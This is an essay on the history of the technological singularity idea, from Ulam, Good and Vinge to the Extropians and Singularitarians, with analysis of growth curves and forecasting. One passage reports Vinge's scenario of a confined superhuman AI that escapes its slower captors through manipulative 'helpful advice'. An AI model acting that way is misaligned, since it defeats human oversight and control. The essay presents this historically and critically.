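# The Singularity in Transhumanist Thought and Its Value for Forecasting Technological Change

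## The word, the movement and the growth curves

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical break in human history caused by greater-than-human intelligence, most likely that of machines. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the word this sense in a 1983 magazine column, the earliest use listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Over the next two decades, transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, adopted the word, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil linked it to trend lines of computing power.

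The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified three ways people use the word "singularity". In the loose sense, it covers any case in which ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers preferred a moderate sense, which he considered the core one, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The differences matter for forecasting because technological change could accelerate and have unpredictable consequences, which would be a singularity in the loose sense, without any machine designing its successor.

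### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, often because it has no value there. The standard example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and a million at x = one millionth, but has no value at zero because division by zero is undefined. A function can also have a singularity where its value stays finite. The absolute value of x equals 0 at x = 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there, so its slope is undefined.

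The example of 1/x suggests both a climb that gets steeper without limit and a point that nobody can get past by following the curve. *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), a post on the blog Brad Ideas, traced the metaphor to these two ideas but objected that history has no undefined points. The rise of language changed what people could think and say so much that nobody could have explained poetry to a creature without speech, yet no one could name the second at which a language fit for Shakespeare arrived. The post suggested instead the image of a blind corner in a road, which drivers cannot see around until they reach it.

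In physics, a spacetime singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). It is hard to call a singularity a place, because there are no locations without a well-behaved geometry. The most widely accepted test is whether some path through spacetime ends, so that a particle or observer on it would "run out of world" after a finite time. Many physicists take such a result as a sign that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, fails at that point. Others hope that it marks some radically new phenomenon.

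A typical black hole has both a singularity and an event horizon, and popular accounts often confuse them. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing, not even light, can escape, so no signal from inside reaches an outside observer. The known laws of physics still hold just inside it, and an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual when crossing it. The singularity lies at the centre, where general relativity can no longer be used to predict what happens. The two are also mathematically separate. Roger Penrose's 1965 theorem, the classic proof that gravitational collapse leads to paths through spacetime that come to an end, does not establish that a horizon forms.

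An event horizon and a singularity support different claims as metaphors for the future. A horizon limits what people can see from their position, though events beyond it may be orderly, whereas a singularity is a failure of the model itself. In a 1983 column, Vinge compared the coming change to the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless placed him in an "event horizon" school, in a taxonomy that Chalmers cites. Yudkowsky's label arguably fits better than Vinge's own image, because in the column Vinge described a world beyond human understanding and did not predict that any quantity would become infinite.

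### From von Neumann to the Extropians

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history a quarter of a century before Vinge. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and one of the founders of modern computing, about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

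In his one sentence, Ulam names technological progress in general as the cause and does not mention superhuman machines, a date or a mechanism. The wording is Ulam's, but some later accounts, such as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, print his summary as a direct quotation from his friend von Neumann.

The phrase may have been more exact than it looks. In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is the most erratic kind, since in any neighbourhood of it the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam did not explain whether either man had this in mind. A page later, though, he described von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. A singularity can block such an extension. By Ulam's account, the method worked very well for the events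 leading to the Second World War and for the war itself. Afterwards, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that Ulam's sentence lacks. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, did not speak of a singularity in the passage that made the paper famous. His term was "intelligence explosion", and his argument goes like this:

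1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

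Writers who quote the passage often omit the condition in its last step. Chalmers does, but Vinge (1993) keeps it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Chalmers spells out the fourth step, which Good covers only briefly. Suppose people built the first such machine. It is better at design than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any they could build. Since they built it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers adds that these successors will actually be built only if each machine does what it is capable of, and that a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the sequence. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems.

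Even if all of this is granted, Good's five steps show only that capability would keep rising, not how fast or how far. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability grows without limit. If the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, every machine still designs a better one, but capability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether improvements get harder to find as machines get better, which the five steps do not establish.

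In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who first match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of "the baby Newton", and who finally teach the machine how it is built and ask it for a better design. He allowed that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling before then, but thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. By "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had happened in any science before, not infinitely fast. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In the 1965 paper, he thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century.

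Academics mostly ignored the argument at the time, and much of the later discussion took place on internet forums and in popular books. Many of the people who kept it going were transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces the name to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 wrote of humanity transcending itself while remaining human. The Extropians, a transhumanist group, formed in California around the philosopher Max More, who had moved there from Britain. They took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More and a friend, Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, with a print run of 50 copies according to the AI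 researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*. An email list followed in 1991 and an Extropy Institute in 1992. Most members were strong libertarians, and Goertzel quotes a definition of transhumanism from them that includes the phrase "avoiding religion and dogma". Transhumanists did not have to believe in the singularity. Bostrom reports that some thought it likely, while others expected no sudden and dramatic change from AI.

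### Three growth curves

Arguments about the singularity rely heavily on the shapes of growth curves, mostly on three of them. Suppose some quantity, such as the speed of the best computer, is 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 10.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 in year 0 and doubles every 10 years equals 2^(t/10) in year t. In year 1000 it is 2^100, a number with 31 digits, and it keeps growing after that but is finite on every date.

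If growth is hyperbolic, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, the intervals add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. After t years, the quantity has grown by a factor of 20/(20 − t), which is the curve 1/x again, with x as the time left until year 20.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling. If the ceiling is 10 and the quantity grows from 1 in year 0 to 2 in year 10, its value in year t is 10/(1 + 9 × (4/9)^(t/10)).

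| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic, ceiling 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 17.5 | 3.36 | 8 | 3.15 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 40 | 16 | −1 (meaningless) | 7.4 |

During the first ten years the three curves are never more than 8 per cent apart. An observer in year 10 whose measurements were off by 10 per cent could fit any of them to the data, even though one predicts steady growth, another infinite growth at a finite date, and the third a plateau. By year 15 the hyperbolic curve is about 40 per cent above the exponential, but the logistic curve can take much longer to distinguish. With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 10, it would still be within 3 per cent of the exponential in year 50, after five doublings, and would fall to about half of it by year 100. A long record of steady doubling is therefore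 weak evidence that the doubling will continue.

The cause of growth can help identify its curve when the data cannot. Growth is exponential when a quantity's rate of increase is proportional to its size, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. In the hyperbolic example, the rate is proportional to the square of the size, so doubling the quantity makes it grow four times as fast. A process that speeds up its own improvement can have this form. Chalmers describes a version that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky condensed in 1996. In it, processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems running on those processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

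Nobody expects a computer of infinite speed. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere, although perhaps far above human level. Many physicists read the infinity in a black hole as a sign that the formula fails before that point, and an infinity in a growth formula is better read the same way. A forecaster can infer from the hyperbolic curve that something must change before year 20, but not what will change or what will come afterwards.

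The exponential curve has no singularity, although people cite it most often when they argue that one is coming. It is easily confused with the hyperbola, and even the Brad Ideas post that objected to the metaphor described 1/x as rising "exponentially" near zero. Whether an event counts as a discontinuity, meaning a departure that the earlier trend would not have predicted, depends on which curve the forecaster had fitted. Someone who had fitted an exponential in year 10 would see the hyperbolic figure for year 17.5 as a break with the past because it is more than double the expected one, while someone who had fitted the hyperbola would see the trend continuing.

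This leaves two questions. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point that most of the growth curves in the argument do not contain, so why did the word spread so far among people who hoped to outgrow human limits? And does someone who expects a singularity forecast technological change any better than someone who simply extends an exponential trend?

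## Vinge's argument, 1983 to 1993

Vinge came to the idea of the singularity through a story he could not write. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised to a human level with a computer. The natural sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same treatment. Vinge once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that GreaterWrong's *Vinge's Law* quotes at length.

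The difficulty is partly one of craft, since an author would have to be as intelligent as the character to know how the character thinks. Vinge thought the problem was larger, because straightforward extrapolation from the technology of his day had led him to a point where he could learn nothing by extrapolating further. He wrote that Mark Twain might have predicted television but a dog never could.

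Vinge first used the word "singularity" for this in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, according to Blaschke's 2003 interview, *Vernor Vinge*. In another interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he explained that he had been thinking of how little information anyone can get out of a black hole. This limit is a property of the event horizon, so his explanation supports Yudkowsky's label for him.

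### The writer's problem

The *Omni* column followed in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that the singularity already troubled a number of science-fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He added that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

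The problem was worst for "hard" science fiction, whose authors try to keep to plausible science. A civilisation able to build starships has presumably had plenty of time to build minds better than human ones. An author who wants human characters to run an interstellar empire must therefore explain why it has not, or else write about characters whom neither author nor reader could understand. When Blaschke asked how writers coped, Vinge said they could have a disaster set technology back or find some way to keep the superhuman intelligences offstage.

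Vinge used several of these devices himself. *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the sequel to his novel *The Peace War*, is set 50 million years in the future. Its characters got there in stasis fields, inside which no time passes, and the rest of humanity vanished while they were inside. They disagree about whether a singularity was the cause, and Vinge never shows the event. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he made superhuman intelligence impossible in some regions of the galaxy, a rule he described to Lightspeed as a "magical assumption".

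*Marooned in Realtime* brought the idea to people who had not read the column. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* later printed a shortened version of Vinge's 1993 paper. The issue's guest editor wrote in his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) that the idea had haunted him since he first came across it in the novel.

The writer's problem shows only that if superhuman intelligence arrives, nobody can write a detailed and realistic account of what it does. It gives no reason to expect that such intelligence will arrive. Even if it does, some outcomes could be predicted without knowing the steps that lead to them. GreaterWrong gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. A spectator who could predict each of its moves could play equally good chess, but a much weaker player can still predict that it will win. Similarly, a forecaster who knew a superhuman machine's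 goal could predict some results without knowing how the machine would achieve them, though a novelist would need to know how in order to write the plot.

### The hardware trend and the date

In March 1993 Vinge turned the writer's problem into a dated forecast. He told participants at a symposium in Ohio that the human era would probably end within a few decades. NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) describes the symposium's purpose as stimulating thinking about the technologies needed to explore space over the next thousand years.

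*The Coming Technological Singularity* opens with four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since any one would be enough.

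Vinge argued that the first three depended largely on better hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Based mostly on this trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The dates made it possible to check the forecast, and the later one has not yet passed.

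Predicting a date from hardware trends requires an estimate of how much hardware is enough. Vinge used the human brain as his standard, and he reported how much experts at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, disagreed about its computing power. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years, near 2012, and a ten-billionfold gap closes in about 66 years, near 2058.

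Most participants accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range is almost the same. But he thought the software would probably take many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware reached parity near the end of Moravec's range, such machines would come well after 2030. The end of Vinge's range therefore depended on hardware reaching parity earlier in Moravec's range, or on one of the other routes succeeding first.

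It is also odd to use a steady curve to date an event after which, in Vinge's words, "our models must be discarded". A forecaster can consistently trust a curve up to some point and no further, but nothing in the hardware curve marks that point. The curve looks the same in the year before computing power passes the human brain as in the year after, so any reason to expect something special to happen then has to come from something other than the curve.

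The steadiness of the curve also needs explaining. At the same symposium, the NASA engineer Marc Millis described how any single technology follows an S-shaped curve until it runs into its physical limits, after which further gains need a new technology with its own S-curve (NASA, *Vision-21*, 1993). On this view, computers can improve steadily over a long period only if engineers keep finding the next technology. Vinge believed that engineers would soon need machines to do much of that design work, and that hardware progress would level off if they could not automate it. If the curve stayed steady, then, it would be partly because machines were already helping to design machines. Some of the self-improvement he predicted could therefore happen without any visible departure from the trend.

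### The analogy with the rise of humankind

Vinge relied mainly on an analogy with evolution to describe what happens once the threshold is crossed. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection tests a design by letting creatures live or die with it. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals.

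The second part of Vinge's argument is that progress would accelerate itself. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he saw no reason why it should not create still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". This is Good's intelligence explosion, and Vinge quoted Good at length. Vinge called the result an "exponential runaway", although steps that come at ever shorter intervals fit the hyperbolic curve better.

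A participant at the symposium asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied, in the panel discussion that NASA published, that the word "design" might have to be weakened. If it means understanding the product as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet, then nobody can design something more intelligent than themselves. But the developers of the largest computer systems were already letting tools produce partial solutions, picking the ones that worked and repeating the process, so they understood the procedure better than the result. Parents, he added, do not understand their children in detail either. The reply removes a logical objection to Good's argument, but it does not establish how quickly such a search would find improvements.

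The analogy with evolution also does not settle how fast the change would be. Vinge suggested that it might come "in the blink of an eye" and asked what the world would be like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards. The rise of humankind was fast only by the standards of natural selection. In a discussion of how civilisation might recover from a collapse, Vinge told Lightspeed that the human race had wandered around for tens of thousands of years because it had no idea what could be done. People could already run simulations in their heads during that time. The precedent makes a large change plausible, but it is a single case, and it fits a slow beginning at least as well as a sudden one.

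In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge held that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. By his definition, very fast technological change that humans still control is not a singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He differed here from von Neumann, who he believed had been thinking of ordinary progress.

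Vinge returned to the writer's problem in the 1993 paper, describing an "opaque wall across the future". Writers had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, he wrote, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon, and even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to belong to a post-human age. Two years later he told *Wired* magazine, in an interview excerpted by Elon University, that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Yet the last part of the 1993 paper describes minds that communicate far faster than speech allows and selves that can be copied, merged, enlarged or shrunk, and it considers whether an immortal being could feel any kinship with the person it used to be. Vinge offered these as best guesses, which is reasonable, but making them assumes that the future beyond the singularity is not completely unknowable.

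### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." His reason here was competition, rather than a trend or the evolutionary analogy. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned such advances would only ensure that somebody else got them first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. This is a claim about politics, and he gave no example of a failed ban outside fiction. It assumes that states could not make an agreement and detect cheating, and that every step towards superhuman machines, including the last, would benefit whoever took it.

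He then considered whether people could build such machines and keep them under control. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining them so that people could inspect their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would seem like about five minutes to the captors, and the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge called such a fast but otherwise human-like mind "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would be faster and also better in kind. He used a dog to illustrate why speed alone is not enough, since a thousand years of a dog's thought would probably not add up to one human insight.

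The other option was to build rules into the machine, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. The strength of this argument depends on how much the rules reduce a machine's ability. If they reduce it only a little, or if customers do not want machines they cannot trust, competition could favour the safer ones.

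Vinge still thought that human choices could matter. He wrote that small things set off avalanches and that people were free to set the initial conditions, although they might not know which nudge was the right one. In notes he added in 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he tied the value of planning to the speed of the change. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and planning for it would be very difficult. In a "soft takeoff", it takes decades, perhaps more than a century, which leaves time for experiment. If the transition took a century, there might be no single year in which a forecaster's trend line failed.

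### What would have counted against it

The abstract of Vinge's 1993 paper is far more confident than the body. In the abstract, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." In the body, he wrote that "maybe it won't happen at all" and tried to list the symptoms people should expect to see in that case. In the symposium version, he based his forecast "largely" on the hardware trend and wrote "I argue" before saying that humanity was on the edge of a great change. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the shortened version, omits both qualifications.

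For Vinge, the main sign that the Singularity would not happen was a levelling-off in hardware performance. He expected this in the early 2000s if brains were ten billion times more powerful than computers, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right that computers could not think. Performance would level off because nobody had managed to automate the design work. People would have some very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". They would probably regard the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

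By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection to his argument, which was that engineers might get all the hardware they needed and still fail to organise it into anything superhuman. He expressed this as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Every thousandfold gain in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear progress. To check his forecast, Vinge therefore recommended watching large software projects and attempts to apply biological principles to large computer networks. He still considered the range from 2005 to 2030 reasonable.

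He also listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, new ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 the delay felt more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. These signs are weaker tests than the flattening of a hardware curve, because ordinary technological progress could produce all of them.

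### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification", or using computers to improve human thought, was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, although his name became attached to the prospect of superhuman machines. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so extending people ought to be simpler than working out what they are and then building a machine with all the same qualities. He suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, and that programmers write decision-making software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving it. He thought a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would greatly help people who had suffered strokes. He judged that the internet was moving fastest of all the projects on his list and might bring about the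 singularity before anything else.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but he said he could not show this. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite". Because humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that began with "fang and talon".

Intelligence amplification was attractive because it would let people take part in the singularity. Vinge told Lightspeed about a friend in robotics who accepted his whole argument except for the claim that the future would be unintelligible. The friend said it would be perfectly intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", which he intended to do. Vinge agreed that the world after the singularity would make sense to people who had amplified their own intelligence, and that they might experience the transition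 as very rapid change that they could still follow.

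## How transhumanists took up the word, 1986 to 2000

Many people, like Vinge's friend in robotics, wanted to keep up with accelerating technological progress. The Extropians were already collecting new words when Vinge gave his 1993 paper, and they had probably added "singularity" by 1994.

### The lexicon and the email list

Max More compiled a list of the Extropians' vocabulary that first appeared around 1992 and had its last substantial update in 1994. In a later version, More (2001) defined the singularity as a "point or short period in our future" when people's self-guided evolution accelerates so much that "nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived". He wrote that it might be powered by nanotechnology (machinery built with molecular precision), neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading (the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer). More said he had edited this version only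 quickly and had not tried to add even the obvious missing terms, so the entry probably dates from 1994 or earlier.

He credited the word to Vinge and dated it to 1986. *Marooned in Realtime* came out that year, three years after the *Omni* column, so the Extropians may well have met the word in the novel. Unlike Vinge's, the definition does not require superhuman intelligence. AI is one of four causes, and the development that accelerates is "our" own, which let readers picture themselves taking part.

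By 1989 the word already had a looser meaning outside the movement. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a piece from that year in *Analog*, in which the writer Marc Stiegler described a time when technology would change so fast that trying to keep up would overwhelm people. He attributed the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people.

More's magazine gave the word little prominence. An index of its run, Reboil's *Extropy*, lists about 175 articles, reviews and regular features, and only two, a piece on wormholes and an interview, have "singularity" in their titles. At least eight titles mention nanotechnology and four mention uploading. Titles are a crude measure, because an article can use a word often without having it in the title, but other Extropian texts also give the word little prominence. More's lexicon names the group's values as boundless expansion,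 self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Eric Watt Forste lists typical Extropian causes: space development, life extension, AI, "smart drugs", cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and memetics (the study of how ideas spread).

The singularity became a subject of its own on the email list, mostly in 1996. That May, a member named Dan Clemmensen predicted that it would occur within a decade. In November, Yudkowsky, who was 17, announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, which contains the argument about ever-faster doublings that Chalmers later cited. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1996) described the essay as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. He said it explained why discussing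 life after the singularity was futile and offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

These claims are hard to reconcile. If nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, nobody can know that it will be good, and there is no reason to hurry. Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had relied on a further premise. He had been sure that "the Powers", a name for superhuman minds also used in Vinge's fiction, would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become one of them.

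Less than two weeks after the announcement, list members were arguing over a form letter to introduce the idea to outsiders. Yudkowsky wanted it to reach most of the human race as soon as possible. He told the others to avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, because they were packaging "the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Damien Sullivan, posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), replied that some members found the strong concept of the singularity more cultish than Extropianism. He asked how peasants in Bangladesh and Africa were supposed to respond to the package. He also doubted both of its main arguments. The doubling of computer power was easy to understand, he wrote, but also the easiest to doubt as a guide to the future. He said members did not agree that any amplification of intelligence had yet happened, let alone that it would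 feed on itself. He suggested defining the singularity as a poetic term, no more accurate than "sunrise".

### *The Spike*

Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer and list member, turned these discussions into a book, *The Spike*, published in Australia in 1997. Clemmensen (1997) wrote in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* that the book's index names essentially everybody who had taken part, and that Broderick quotes many of them at length. Broderick expected the upheaval around 2050, perhaps as early as 2030.

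The title took one side in a disagreement among list members about what shape the change would have. Some expected a spike, an abrupt break that would probably begin with a small group of people. Others expected a "swell", which would involve more people from the start and take longer. An exponential curve resembles a spike on any ordinary graph, because the last three doublings account for seven-eighths of its height, whichever year the graph ends. A spike at the right-hand edge of a chart may therefore be steady growth, so the chart cannot show which camp was right.

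Broderick also distinguished between a "Transcension", an "Inflexion Point" and an "Event Horizon". Yudkowsky (1997), in *Review of "The Spike"*, liked the distinction and declared himself an advocate of Transcension. He objected that Broderick spent too long on what life would be like afterwards, which he considered a huge waste of time when people should be working out how to get there. Broderick had said in print that he was horrified by Yudkowsky's suggestion of tinkering with children's brains.

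*The Spike* did not make the word famous. In *THE SPIKE reviewed*, Broderick (1997) reported many good radio interviews but surprisingly few newspaper or magazine reviews. He called two of the reviews "venomous and patronising", one of them by a former chairman of Australia's Commission for the Future. When Yudkowsky reviewed the book, he could not find a copy for sale in the United States.

Some list members used the word while rejecting what More's lexicon said about it. In *Re: The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that knowledge of the future improves a little at a time, so there is "no cliff" beyond which people know nothing. He pointed out that a banking expert already knows things that bear on banking after the singularity. Two months later, he and More disputed Vinge's timing in a debate with Vinge, which is preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge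 singularity discussion* (1998).

### From believers to activists

Mark Plus, who also wrote for *Extropy*, coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky asked him for the word and changed its meaning. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) reserved it for people who act to make the singularity more likely, which excluded those who merely thought it probable.

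Yudkowsky argued for acting quickly because, if humanity survives long enough, somebody will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can choose only which comes first. He preferred a superintelligence because, unlike a weapon, it could have a conscience. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short worldwide war, so he wanted AI to arrive before it. Even so, he opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology, partly because he thought rogue states or terrorists would then develop it instead, and partly because he thought regulation would spread to AI. Like Vinge's case that nobody could prevent the singularity, this argument assumes that no agreement to delay could hold. It also assumes that a superintelligence would be less dangerous than the weapon it forestalls, though in the same document Yudkowsky accepted that superintelligences might break people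 up for "spare atoms".

Two of the principles restricted how the word could be used. Under "Ultratechnology", the singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology. Anyone who identified it with a particular religion's Apocalypse could go on believing that but ought to keep quiet about it. Under "Globalism", someone who hoped to be the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind might well cause a singularity but was not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky said he wrote such rules to make the community more cohesive and to make it possible to say what "Singularitarians think".

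In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) also proposed creating an institution and set 2010 as a target date. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. A separate email list, SL4, had started that February. It was named after "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how radical a future a person could contemplate without alarm. The new group still recruited from among transhumanists. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Worley advised readers who did not know transhumanist ideas to read the transhumanists' own FAQ first.

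### The declaration, the FAQ and the factions

In the same years another group of transhumanists wrote founding texts in which the singularity had little or no place. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce set up the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 as a more academic and politically broader body than the Extropy Institute. The 22 people who drew up *The Transhumanist Declaration* that year (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) included Bostrom and Pearce but also the Extropians More and Tom Morrow. The declaration covers ageing, the limits of human and artificial intellects, suffering and the risk of extinction, but does not use the word "singularity". Nor does the version that the association, by then called Humanity+, adopted in 2009.

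The drafters knew the word well, so they probably left it out on purpose. When Bostrom (1998) announced the text to the email list in *Transhumanist Declaration*, he offered a one-sentence definition of transhumanism for use in conversation and quoted another from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who ran a large website on such ideas. Both definitions were about what people should do with technology. The declaration had 22 authors, who disagreed about whether a sudden break was coming, and it needed wording that all of them could sign. This explanation is an inference from the list of names, since none of them gave a reason.

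In July 1998, Bostrom added questions about the singularity, uploading and transhumanist art to the draft of the *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998, *FAQ: General questions*). Close to a hundred people eventually contributed to the FAQ, including More and Yudkowsky, and the association adopted it in 2001. The answer about the singularity in later editions is cautious. It attributes the idea of the singularity to "some thinkers", describes the singularity as a point at which the curve of progress becomes almost vertical, and gives self-improving intelligence as the most likely cause.

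The sociologist James Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, explains this history in terms of factions. In his account, the Extropians expected an imminent and total break with the social order, and the association set that message aside to win a hearing from mainstream academics. The association then "soon found themselves outflanked" by the Singularitarians, whom he calls a "millennialist spinoff sect". He adds that most Singularitarians expected the singularity by 2050 but that, according to a 2008 survey, only a minority of transhumanists did. Hughes worked on the association's FAQ, so when he calls the Singularitarians a "sect", he is a member of one faction describing another. His account also makes the Extropians sound more united than they were on the email list, where Sullivan, Hanson and More each objected to some part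 of the idea.

### Why the word spread

The best-documented way the word reached these transhumanists is through science fiction. Yudkowsky took Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* out of a library, read one sentence about the singularity on page 47 and thought "Yes, he's right", and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. At least six other entries in More's lexicon credit or cite science-fiction writers, including David Brin, Greg Bear and Charles Platt. Sullivan's pen name echoes the name of a character in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Yudkowsky traced Singularitarian thought back through transhumanist anarcho-capitalism to libertarian science fiction.

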